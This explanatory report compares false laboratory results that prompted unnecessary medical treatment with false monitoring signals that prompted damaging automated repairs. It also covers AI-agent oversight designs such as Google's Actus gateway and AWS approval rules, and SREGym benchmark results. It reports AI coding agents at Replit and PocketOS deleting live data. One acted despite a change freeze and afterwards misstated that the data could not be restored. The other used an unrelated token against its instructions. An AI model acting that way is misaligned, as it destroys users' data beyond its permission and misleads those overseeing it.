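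Other patients came to no reported harm. Dewey and colleagues describe an 81-year-old woman with leukemia whose potassium read 7.5 mmol/L although her ECG was normal. Doctors gave her insulin, glucose, calcium and bicarbonate. Staff then carried a new sample to the laboratory by hand, to avoid damaging the white cells in the pneumatic tube, and it read 3.9. But they had drawn this sample two hours after treatment began, so the drugs could have caused some of the fall. One reason Dewey and colleagues concluded that the first result was false is that insulin usually lowers potassium by only 0.5 to 1.5 mmol/L, and the reading had fallen by 3.6. A new sample drawn before treatment would have been easier to interpret.

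An 88-year-old man with the same leukemia had a potassium of 4.5 at one hospital and 6.7 at another later that day. Le and Geary (2020) report in *A Case of Hyperkalemia Versus Pseudohyperkalemia in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* that doctors gave him fluid and furosemide, after which the reading rose to 9.4. A bedside test then gave 3.8, and the emergency doctors stopped treating him. He had more high readings during the same stay, and at least once the hospital gave him a full course of drugs for high potassium, even though the staff had already established that his readings could be badly wrong.

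### Surgery and chemotherapy after false pregnancy tests

Human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG) is a hormone made during pregnancy. Some rare tumours also make it, including choriocarcinoma, a cancer that can develop from placental tissue after a pregnancy. If a woman has hCG in her blood and is not pregnant, her doctors may suspect this cancer even when they cannot find a tumour. The cancer can grow fast, and early treatment can cure it, so they have good reason to start quickly.

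In 2000 Rotmensch and Cole reported on 12 women who had received this diagnosis because their hCG tests kept coming back positive. Most had undergone surgery, chemotherapy or both, with little effect on the readings. Rotmensch and Cole found no hCG in the women's urine, and different manufacturers' tests gave widely varying results on the same blood. All 12 diagnoses were false because the women's own antibodies had interfered with the blood test. Their doctors stopped treatment. Rotmensch and Cole recommended requiring a urine test before diagnosis and treatment.

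The best-known patient is Jennifer Rufer. *Trusting numbers* (White, 2002) summarises her case without naming her. She was 22 when she saw a doctor about irregular bleeding. Her hCG was between 250 and 350 units (normal is below 5), but ultrasound showed no pregnancy and scans showed no tumour. Her doctors diagnosed a hidden tumour and began chemotherapy. After many months her hCG had not changed, so surgeons removed her uterus, but they found no cancer in it. Her hCG readings fell after the operation, then returned to their old level. When a scan showed two suspicious spots on her right lung, surgeons removed part of the lung, and that tissue was also unremarkable. In *Rufer v. Abbott Laboratories* (2005), the Supreme Court of Washington noted that none of this treatment turned out to be medically warranted.

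According to CBS News, Rufer's doctor ran the same test 44 times and did not try a different one until after her cancer treatment had begun. Every repeat gave the same result because the same antibodies were still in her blood. The scans, the failed chemotherapy and two tissue examinations had given the doctors reason to doubt the diagnosis. White quotes the hospital's head of obstetrics at the time as saying that "you just don't question the test" after using it for years.

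*The Rufer verdict* (2001) reports that the University of Washington blamed the manufacturer, Abbott, for not warning doctors about false positives. Rufer's lawyers argued that the doctors should have known, because journals had described this kind of interference for over 20 years and Abbott had published warnings about the test's limits.

*A phantom human chorionic gonadotropin in the case of molar pregnancy* cites a study of 83 false-positive hCG cases in which 62 women (75%) had unnecessary chemotherapy or an unnecessary hysterectomy. The share among all women with a false-positive result is probably much lower, because researchers were less likely to hear about cases that doctors quickly recognised as false.

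### Transfusions for falsely low platelet counts

*Pseudothrombocytopenia Inducing Nonindicated Platelet Transfusion after Cardiac Surgery* (Ceran, Schlömmer and colleagues, 2021) describes a 65-year-old woman in intensive care in Vienna. Eight days after a complicated heart operation, her platelet count was 39 billion per litre. A count below 100 billion suggests a medium to high risk of bleeding, but she showed no signs of bleeding, and in another test her blood clotted at least as readily as normal.

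Her doctors gave her platelets, and the count fell to 28. They gave her more the next day, and it fell to 24. Two days after the first low count, they collected blood in a tube containing citrate instead of EDTA, and the count was a normal 216. Her platelets had been clumping in the EDTA tubes. Ceran and colleagues report no injury from the two transfusions, although platelet transfusions can cause allergic reactions, infection and lung damage.

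In this case, as in Rufer's and that of the man with lymphoma, the treatment did not correct the reading, and the doctors responded with more treatment. When a treatment that normally works has no effect on a reading, the reading may be wrong. It may also be right, because some tumours resist chemotherapy and some patients destroy the platelets they receive, but the lack of effect is a good reason to try a different kind of test before giving another dose.

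Ali, Badawy and Mohamed (2025), in *EDTA-dependent pseudothrombocytopenia mimicking dengue-associated severe thrombocytopenia*, describe a 24-year-old man in Saudi Arabia whose platelet count was measured at 25. His doctors suspected dengue fever, which can lower platelets. The hospital had already prepared platelets for him when the head of the laboratory told the doctors that a blood smear showed platelet clumps. Two samples taken together then gave counts of 42 in EDTA and 191 in citrate. The patient went home after two days, and Ali and colleagues record no transfusion.

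Falsely low counts can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. Ali and colleagues cite a breast cancer patient in Brazil whose chemotherapy was delayed by a falsely low count. Some patients have had much more invasive care than a transfusion. *Ethylene Diamine Tetra Acetate-Induced Pseudo Thrombocytopenia (EDTA-PTCP) in an Adolescent* cites reports of bone marrow biopsies, long-term steroids and even removal of the spleen.

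### The wrong blood group

A 64-year-old woman in Germany began to bleed heavily inside her abdomen a few hours after a bowel examination. Rudlof, Just and colleagues describe her case in *Mismatched transfusion of 8 AB0-incompatible units of packed red blood cells* (2011). Staff sent the laboratory two tubes labelled with her name, and a technician tested one and found blood group A. Because she was in critical condition, doctors gave her two units of group A blood without first testing her blood group at the bedside.

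They did perform the bedside test before the next four units, and it also showed group A. She received two more units after surgery, eight in all. The next morning a second technician tested the other tube and found group O. A rerun of the first tube gave A again, and so did a new sample from the patient. Genetic tests and an old record from another hospital established that she was group O. The first tube had contained another patient's blood.

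The bedside test and the new sample both misled because the patient had already received group A donor blood. A bedside test before the first unit would probably have exposed the error, and Rudlof and colleagues argue that there is nearly always time for one while the blood is on its way. The laboratory also had the second tube from the start but did not test it until the next day.

Group O patients have antibodies that attack group A cells, and other patients have died after a single mismatched unit. This woman never developed the severe reaction her doctors feared, possibly because she had lost most of her antibodies through the bleeding. She died of organ failure four weeks later. Rudlof and colleagues attribute her death to unsuitable early treatment of porphyria, a metabolic disease still undiagnosed when she was admitted, and not to the transfusion.

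UK data suggest that mislabelled samples rarely lead to mismatched transfusions. Narayan, Hughes and Poles, reporting for the national scheme Serious Hazards of Transfusion, count 37 transfusions of red cells of an incompatible group between 2016 and 2025, and 2,949 near misses that could have had the same result. In the vast majority of the near misses, a tube labelled with one patient's name held another patient's blood. Laboratories would have missed many of these errors without an earlier blood group on file for comparison.

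The near misses and the actual transfusions mostly arose from different errors, so dividing 37 by 2,949 does not give the chance that a mislabelled tube leads to harm. Of 44 incompatible red cell transfusions from 2015 to 2025, 17 began when staff collected the wrong unit of blood and 20 when they gave a unit to the wrong patient. All other causes, including mislabelled samples, accounted for seven. The Biomedical Scientist's *Improving transfusion safety* attributes one of the five cases in 2022 to an old sample that contained the wrong patient's blood. Two patients died that year after incompatible transfusions, but IHEEM, a UK institute for healthcare engineers, reports that both errors began when staff collected the wrong unit.

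Precautions against transfusing mismatched blood must also allow urgent treatment. Narayan and colleagues link 15 deaths in 2025 to delayed transfusions and none to transfusions of an incompatible blood group.

A sample from the wrong patient can do less visible damage. Swarbrick, Tuckley and Wroe, writing for the same scheme, describe a patient whose body was destroying transfused platelets. Doctors suspected antibodies, which would have required specially matched platelets, but a test found none. Over several weeks the patient received more than 20 units of ordinary platelets. A repeat test then found several antibodies and a completely different tissue type, showing that the earlier sample had come from someone else. The investigators did not find that the error had affected the patient's wellbeing.

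### How often errors change treatment

Doctors tend to publish severe or instructive cases. Journals are unlikely to include a patient who receives one unnecessary dose and recovers, or one who dies after treatment for a false result that nobody questions. Published cases therefore cannot show what share of false results causes harm. To estimate that share, researchers have to start with a set of errors and find out what happened to each patient.

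In *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, Plebani and Carraro (1997) examined how mistakes in a laboratory that handles urgent tests affected patients. About 74% of the mistakes did not affect the patient's outcome. Another 19% led to unnecessary further tests, and 6.4%, affecting 12 patients, led to inappropriate care or an inappropriate change of treatment.

The researchers repeated the study in 2006, and Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007) describes the results. For three months, doctors and nurses in four hospital departments reported any result they found suspicious, and a laboratory physician visited daily to investigate. The doctors and nurses questioned 393 results out of 51,746 tests, and the laboratory confirmed 160 as errors. Westgard reports that 46 of these errors (29%) led to inappropriate patient care. Those 46 errors amount to about nine in every 10,000 tests.

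Errors became less common between the two studies, so the share that led to inappropriate care is unlikely to have risen from 6.4% to 29%. The second study may have defined inappropriate care more broadly. If its 46 cases include unnecessary tests, the comparable figure from the first study is about 25%, which is close to 29%.

Westgard also reports that 24 of the 46 errors that led to inappropriate care were analytical. Analytical errors made up 15% of all 160 errors, which is also 24, so either every analytical error led to inappropriate care or one of the numbers is wrong. The figures are therefore weak evidence that analytical errors are the most harmful kind.

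*The Impact of Undetected In Vitro Hemolysis or Sample Contamination* (O'Hara, Wheatley and Kazmierczak, 2020) covers 100 emergency admissions in Oregon, all with a high potassium reading from a bedside analyser. Most bedside analysers cannot detect hemolysis. The researchers compared each reading with a laboratory test and judged 40 to be false. Six of these 40 patients had repeat tests because of the false reading, and another five had their care changed.

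| Source | Errors followed | Led to extra tests | Changed the patient's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plebani and Carraro | About 190 errors of all kinds | 19% | 6.4% |
| Westgard, on the 2006 study | 160 errors of all kinds | Possibly included in the next column | 29% |
| O'Hara and colleagues | 40 false high potassium readings | 15% | 12.5% |
| Gudgeon and Pereira, on the 2021 leukemia study | 49 false high potassium episodes | Not given | 35% treated, 12% with low potassium afterwards |

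A change in care does not necessarily injure the patient, and only the leukemia figures measure a specific physical harm. The leukemia patients had unusually high false readings, and their samples often had no hemolysis warning, so the rate of harm may be lower in other patients.

The harmful share in the two Italian studies could also be too low or too high, because the studies include only errors that a doctor or nurse noticed. If a doctor believed a false result and treated the patient for it, the error might never have been counted, which would make the share too low. But staff also had little reason to report a wrong result that made no difference, and missing those would make it too high. Lippi (2010), in *Quality in laboratory diagnostics*, suggests that there are many errors of this second kind, estimating that about three-quarters of laboratory errors produce results that look normal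 and roughly one-sixth could harm the patient's care.

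## False signals in computer systems, and repairs made on them

In October 2025, health checks at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, failed on servers that were working normally. Automatic software took those servers out of service, and customers got connection errors because too few servers remained. This failure is the closest counterpart in computing to treating a patient for a false potassium result. The cases in which AI agents deleted live data in 2025 and 2026 are less similar, because none of them clearly began with a false reading.

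### How telemetry misleads

Telemetry can mislead because the data is wrong, or because correct data looks like a sign of a fault. The common problems are:

- Stale data. A reading can be correct when software takes it and wrong by the time software acts on it. AWS runs several copies of a program that installs lists of network addresses for its database service, DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy checked that its list was newer than the installed one and then ran into long delays. Another copy meanwhile installed a still newer list, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one.
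- Missing data. If the program that reports errors crashes, the error count drops to zero, which looks like a recovery. If monitoring software treats silence as failure, a broken network link makes a healthy server look dead.
- A faulty monitor. Broadcom's *DX APM Infrastructure Agent Generates False Alerts for Azure Metrics* describes monitoring software that sent "Danger" alerts about metrics at 100%, although users had set the alert for values below 100%.
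- Mislabelled machines. Suppose a company replaces a server and gives its network address to a different one. If the monitoring software still files readings from that address under the old name, an agent may restart the wrong machine.
- Sampling. Monitoring software often keeps only some traces, to save storage. If it keeps one in 100 at random and 50 requests fail, the chance that it keeps none of the failed ones is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%.
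- Averaging. If 99 requests take 0.1 seconds each and one takes 20 seconds, the average is 0.3 seconds. An alert set at 0.5 seconds will not go out.
- Clock differences. Suppose a database fails at 12:00:00 and the shop that depends on it reports errors one second later. If the database server's clock runs three seconds fast, its log puts the failure at 12:00:03, so the shop's errors seem to have come first.
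- Normal activity that looks abnormal. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, describe a computer that restarts on schedule every night and sets off a surge of alerts each time.
- Symptoms far from their cause. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, give the example of an online shop in which a slow shipping service also slows the checkout and the pages that customers see. Zhao and colleagues add that retries and queues can make an affected service look worse than the one that caused the trouble.

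An attacker may also plant false signals, for example by sending requests that write misleading messages into a log.

Some of these problems hide real faults. Microsoft's *Intelligent monitoring* describes a study of a year of the company's incidents, which found six main reasons monitoring missed problems. Buggy monitors were one, but missing monitors and alerts accounted for over 40% of the failures. As with falsely normal potassium results, a rule for confirming alarms cannot catch these faults.

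### How often normal behaviour looks abnormal

Lee and colleagues measured how often signals look abnormal when nothing is wrong. They used ten days of telemetry from a banking application, which included 136 incidents caused by deliberately injected faults. They set aside a 30-minute window for each incident, with a five-minute margin on either side, and divided the remaining fault-free time into ten-minute windows. They then ran the screening software that an existing diagnostic agent uses to pick out suspicious signals.

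For metrics, the software calculates a score

*z* = |*v* − *μ*| / *σ*,

where *v* is the most unusual reading in the window, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation over a few minutes beforehand. It flags any metric that scores above 3.

On one server, the software flagged memory use in 97% of the fault-free windows. Memory use rose and fell in a five-minute cycle because the program routinely discarded data it no longer needed, a process called garbage collection. The few minutes used for comparison did not cover the full range of this cycle, so *σ* was too small. In an invented example where memory use averages 50%, a routine rise to 65% would score 5 if *σ* were 3 points, but 1.5 if *σ* were 10 points. When Lee and colleagues calculated *μ* and *σ* from the whole fault-free period, the software flagged memory use in only 4% of the windows.

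The software flags log entries that contain words such as "error" or "failure". Each routine garbage collection writes an entry with the words "Allocation Failure", so the software flagged the garbage collection logs on four servers in 82–87% of the fault-free windows. The server that wrote the log was the root cause in only 8–15% of the incidents where the log appeared.

The log is almost useless as evidence against the server because it also appears in 82% of fault-free periods. Even if it appeared in every incident the server caused, finding it would multiply the odds that the server is at fault by at most 1/0.82, or about 1.22. A different memory metric on one of the same servers crossed the limit in only 17 windows in ten days, and 13 of those were during incidents. The agent received both signals in the same format, with nothing to show that one was routine and the other rare.

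The software flagged the faulty component in 99% of incidents but gave it the highest score in only 8%, so an agent that always blamed the most abnormal-looking component would usually be wrong. These percentages come from one application, artificial faults and one screening method, so they are not reliable estimates for other systems. But the cause of the error is probably common, because many alerts compare a reading with a fixed limit or with readings from the last few minutes.

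Memory use had risen, and the log did contain the word "failure", so rereading either one would have given the same result. The mistake was like comparing a patient's result with the wrong normal range.

### How many alerts are false

Published false-alert rates for large cloud services vary as widely as laboratory error rates, partly for the same reason. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. False alarms made up 11.0% of incidents in generative AI services and 3.8% in other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also missed more incidents. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in the others. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors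 were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service.

*Bian Que* (2026), which describes an AI system for running online services, gives a much higher figure. In the month before the system came into use, 80% of alerts required no response from engineers. In the six months afterwards, the number of alerts fell by three-quarters, and the share that required no response fell to 15%.

Some non-actionable alerts are true, such as an alert about a brief slowdown that ends by itself, so the share of false alerts was probably below 80%. The Microsoft figures are lower partly because they count incidents, and many alerts probably never become incidents.

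The *Bian Que* figures also allow a rough check on whether the system suppressed useful alerts. Before it came into use, 20 of every 100 alerts needed action. Afterwards there were 25 alerts for every 100 earlier ones, and about 21 of them (85%) needed action. The number of useful alerts hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring. But the number of real faults may have changed between the two periods, and the later count would not include alerts that the system wrongly suppressed.

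Yu and colleagues collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day. Some sent tens of thousands a day without a single failure, so their alerts had a positive predictive value of zero. One reason was that engineers had set fixed limits too low, such as 40% processor use. The readings were accurate, but an agent that restarted a server after each such alert would make thousands of needless repairs a day.

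### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, after the slow program installed its old address list. A clean-up process deleted that list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB in Northern Virginia with no addresses. Customers and other AWS services could not connect to it until engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 AM.

DynamoDB's failure had also disrupted the system that starts new virtual servers. When that system recovered at about 5:30 AM, it had a backlog of network settings to send out, and new servers started running before their settings arrived.

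This delay affected AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. A separate subsystem regularly checks the load balancers' own machines and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail. The subsystem put new servers into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed on healthy machines. The same machine could fail one check and pass the next, so the software kept removing machines and putting them back.

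All this switching overloaded the checking subsystem and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole data centre zones out of use for some load balancers. Applications had connection errors if the remaining machines could not handle their traffic. From 7:04 AM the failed checks also led software to shut down servers used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, while AWS was still struggling to start replacements.

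AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. The machines then handled traffic normally, which is good evidence that the failed checks had been false. Engineers switched the failover on again at 2:09 PM, after the underlying problem had gone.

AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The limit reduces the damage when the checks are wrong, but does not make them more accurate.

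### The GitHub outages of September 2012

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had two outages after its software switched away from a database server that was overloaded but still working. GitHub had installed a group of three database servers in August 2012. The active server handled changes, and the software was supposed to make another server active if that one failed.

GitHub (2012) reported that on 10 September a change to the database's structure put more load on the active server than staff had seen during earlier changes of this kind. The server failed its health checks, so the software stopped the database on it and made another server active. The new server had little of the commonly used data in memory, so it ran slowly. It soon failed its checks too, and the software made the original server active again. An engineer then disabled all the checks, and the site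 slowly recovered as data filled the server's memory.

On Tuesday a developer noticed that the standby server was returning wrong results. With the automatic software disabled, the standby had never begun copying from the correct server. When the engineer turned the software back on, it crashed and left the three servers in two groups that ignored most of each other's messages. At 8:19 AM the software made an out-of-date server active, although its settings required a majority of the servers to agree first. Staff shut that server down seven minutes later, which took the whole site offline. During those seven minutes, people without permission could reach 16 private code repositories. The two outages together lasted an hour and 46 minutes, and service was very slow for another hour.

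GitHub changed its settings so that only staff could start a failover of the main database. It wrote that if anyone on its operations team had been asked whether to perform the failovers, the answer would have been "a resounding no". That is easier to say afterwards, and if the database really had failed, waiting for a person would lengthen the outage.

In *Automating master failover is possible but needs care*, Matsunobu (2012), who had written a widely used database failover tool, advised against starting an automatic failover just because a server has too many connections, and against repeating one. Heavy load can make the first server unreachable and then overwhelm its replacement, which is slower because its memory is not yet full of useful data. The Stack, covering more recent GitHub outages, also found that failovers under peak load rarely brought immediate relief, and staff often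 had to turn traffic away instead.

A real fault can also end before a repair does. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a 43-second loss of connection between its network hub and its main data centre. That loss set off events that degraded the service for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

### Deletions by AI agents

The best-known deletions involved coding agents, which write and change software, but these agents also had permission to change live systems, as a repair agent would.

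In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted a live database containing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. He had not realised that the development and live versions of the application shared one database.

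According to Fortune (2025), the agent said it ran the destructive commands after database queries returned nothing. The agent is a weak source, as it also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin then restored it. If the explanation is true, the queries may have failed, or they may have correctly returned nothing because they were run in the wrong place. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

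**Kiro.** Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times article summarised by The Standard. The article said that the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon disputes the reporting.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second such event had affected AWS. The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

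Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. In its reply, Amazon does not say what information Kiro was acting on.

The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

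The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single deletion request. Nine seconds later, the company's live data was gone. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" that the deletion would affect only the test system. This explanation, too, may be unreliable, but the command and the loss of the live data support the main point. The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but, as at Replit, written instructions alone did not prevent the deletion.

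Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. A deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane believed that the recent backups were also gone and restored the service from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, although they still existed. This display was a false reading, but it appeared after the deletion and so did not cause the deletion.

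### Which cases began with a false reading

The table sorts the cases by the information that led to the damaging action. A reading counts as false if it did not match the state of the system when the software acted on the reading. It counts as true but wrongly interpreted if it was accurate but did not justify the action.

| Case | What the software or agent relied on | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, address list | A check that was out of date by the time the program acted | False reading |
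| AWS, load balancers | Failed checks on healthy machines | False reading |
| GitHub, Monday | Failed checks on an overloaded but working database | True reading, wrongly interpreted |
| GitHub, Tuesday | An incomplete view of the other servers after a crash | False reading |
| Replit | Empty query results, according to the agent | Uncertain; probably a true reading, wrongly interpreted |
| Kiro | Unknown | Uncertain; closest to action without any reading |
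| PocketOS | A guess that the deletion would affect only the test system | Action without any reading |

The AWS load balancer incident and GitHub's Monday outage both began with failed health checks, but for different reasons. At AWS the machines were healthy and the fault was in the system that checked them, much as hemolysis spoils a sample from a patient whose potassium is normal. At GitHub the database really was responding too slowly, but the software wrongly treated an overloaded server as a failed one.

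The PocketOS case could arguably go in a different row, because the credentials really were mismatched. But the mismatch gave the agent no reason to think the volume was safe to delete, and the agent did not check whether it was.

Cases are easier to sort afterwards than to diagnose at the time. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) met this problem in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* when they separated an agent's wrong diagnoses into those where it misread the evidence and those where the evidence was missing. Their auditing program had the correct answer, so it could find a convincing trail of evidence that nobody would have picked out without knowing that answer. Companies also write outage reports after they know the cause. Like published medical cases, these reports cannot show how common each category is.

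Only the false readings correspond to spurious laboratory results, and a suitable second reading could have exposed them. A test connection over a working network path would probably have shown that AWS's machines were healthy. In GitHub's Monday incident, a repeated health check would have failed again, and the software needed information about the unusual load on the database. At PocketOS, the agent needed to look up which system used the volume before it sent the deletion request.

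## What current repair agents do with doubtful signals

Most published repair agents can do little damage when an alert is false, because they have no permission to change anything. When researchers give agents that permission, the agents often settle on the first abnormal signal they find, and some test runs have ended with more failed or slow requests than a run with no agent. Companies are nevertheless giving agents more authority, and Google already lets one repair minor incidents without human approval.

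### What published agents may do

Zhao and colleagues searched for work up to August 2026 and graded 22 systems by what each did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen only advise (L1), six investigate without changing anything (L2), and none makes changes with a person's approval (L3). The other two, Nissist and Stratus, make some changes without asking (L4).

Nissist follows an organisation's troubleshooting guides. It carries out the steps its software supports and hands the rest to the engineer on call. Its developers tried it with 20 engineers and five incidents. Stratus uses several cooperating agents and can undo its own changes, but the evidence for it comes from test environments.

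Zhao and colleagues found no controlled comparison of how live services fared with and without either system. The only evidence of that kind in their survey concerns Narya, an older program that predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Its developers measured its results in live use for fifteen months. They could do this partly because Narya chooses from a short list of actions with easily measured outcomes, a much narrower job than repairing whatever breaks.

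The survey covers 22 systems and excludes claims that appear only in marketing. It does not include two agents that can change live systems, one described by Google and the other by Amazon.

### Google's agent and its gateway

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent Google designed as the first responder to alerts in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping computer systems running. The agent runs several investigations in parallel, looks for the cause and selects a mitigation. An engineer must approve the mitigation if the operation is critical, but in minor incidents the agent goes ahead alone. It then waits for a set time and investigates again if the alert has not cleared.

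Google also grades autonomy from L0 to L4, but its labels mean different things from those of Zhao and colleagues:

| What the software may do | Zhao and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and advise, while a person makes every change | L1 and L2 | L1 |
| Make a change once a person has approved it | L3 | L2 |
| Make limited changes in defined situations without asking | L4 | L3 |
| Plan and carry out several steps in unfamiliar incidents without asking | No equivalent | L4 |

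AI Operator therefore works at Google's L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that an agent moves up to L3 only for specific, well-defined situations, and only after sustained success on past incidents for which experts have verified the correct response.

The agent cannot change a live system directly. It sends a request to a separate gateway called Actus, which applies fixed rules to every request:

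- Actus offers the agent a list of permitted tools, such as one that redirects traffic, and turns the agent's request into an exact plan.
- It performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything.
- It checks that the action addresses an open incident.
- It checks for other actions already in progress.
- If the risk score is high or the system is in an unusual state, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the plan.
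- After the action, it checks whether the mitigation succeeded.

Engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions or cancels all permission to act without approval.

A gateway like this might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. That agent was not responding to an incident, so it would have failed the check for an open incident. Google also requires a check for spare capacity before an agent diverts traffic from a group of machines, a precaution similar to the limit AWS put on its load balancers.

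But none of these checks takes a second reading of the original signal. A dry run predicts what a repair would do but doesn't establish that one is needed. The open-incident check passes even if the incident came from a false alert. The risk assessment considers factors such as releases in progress, other incidents and the time of day, so a repair based on a false alert could look safe when little else is happening. Any confirmation of the alert has to come from AI Operator's own investigation.

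Waiting to see whether an alert clears after a repair is also a weak check. An alert caused by a passing fault in the monitoring system will clear on its own, and the agent will seem to have repaired something. Doctors faced the same problem with the 81-year-old woman whose new sample came after treatment had begun.

Google's evaluation data may also contain too few false alarms. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which mitigations were used, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each one. Google then grades its agents against these answers. An alert that needed no repair has no mitigation to record, so unless Google adds such alerts separately, the agents will rarely be tested on cases where they should do nothing.

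AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no success rate for it and no count of unnecessary repairs. They do give results for two advisory tools. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers a suggested cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. Dashboards that gather evidence about an incident cut that time by roughly 44% for the incidents they cover. An engineer judged the evidence in both cases, so we can infer little from these figures about an agent that acts alone.

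Another of Google's tools, AI Alert, intercepts an alert before an engineer sees it and spends about two minutes collecting related readings, recent releases and similar past incidents. It cannot change anything. Papapanagiotou and colleagues stress that any delay is harmful, so Google presumably thinks the extra information is worth a wait of about two minutes, but not much longer.

### Amazon's approval rule

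Amazon's repair agent, AWS Ops Agent, was called DevOps Agent until recently. AWS had advised customers to give it read-only permissions, but in June 2026 the company released *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", or changes that a person has authorised. The agent now proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

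Customers decide which actions the agent may ever take. According to the AWS user guide, quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an operator must also approve each action when it is about to run. The agent's access then covers only that operation, so permission to restart one server does not let it restart another. AWS's *API ApprovalAction* shows that the service pauses the agent's call to a tool, and that the approval can carry the identifier of the paused call. This arrangement is L3 on the scale of Zhao and colleagues, whose survey found no published system at that level.

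Approval adds an engineer's judgment but not necessarily a second reading. If the engineer looks at the same alert and the agent's explanation of it, one false reading can mislead them both. AWS says its agent checks whether each action is safe to apply and afterwards confirms that the issue is resolved. As with Google's gateway, an action can pass the safety check even if the alert that prompted it is false.

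### Harmless disturbances in SREGym

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cope with irrelevant signals. Their benchmark contains 90 problems in working copies of online applications, including a shop and a hotel booking service. An agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and run commands that change the system. It submits a diagnosis, then attempts a repair.

A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the component where the fault began. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are favourable. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grading model agreed with a human expert on 95. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

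The researchers ran every problem with and without what they call noise. In the noisy runs, the benchmark started two randomly chosen two-minute disturbances every five minutes. A disturbance might restart an unrelated program, delay some network traffic or give a machine extra work. None caused the failure, and all ended without repair. At least one disturbance was under way 40% to 80% of the time, depending on how much the two overlapped.

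| Agent | Model | Correct diagnoses, no noise | Correct diagnoses, noise | Successful repairs, no noise | Successful repairs, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus | Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stratus is the L4 system from the survey. Each percentage covers 270 runs, three per problem. Claude Code made 196 correct diagnoses without noise and 169 with it, while its successful repairs barely changed, from 204 to 206. An agent can sometimes repair a fault it misdiagnosed, for example by restarting the right program for the wrong reason.

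Clark and colleagues conclude that noise affects repairs less than diagnoses. That holds for Claude Code and Codex, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 212 successful repairs to 165, the largest drop in the table. This may be because Stratus undoes a repair if it judges that the repair failed, and a harmless disturbance just after a good repair could make it look like a failure. The drop in diagnoses with Kimi K2.5 was only six runs and could be chance.

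On 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code did better with noise, making correct diagnoses in 20 of 39 noisy runs and 15 of 39 quiet ones. With so few problems, a difference of five runs is weak evidence that noise helped.

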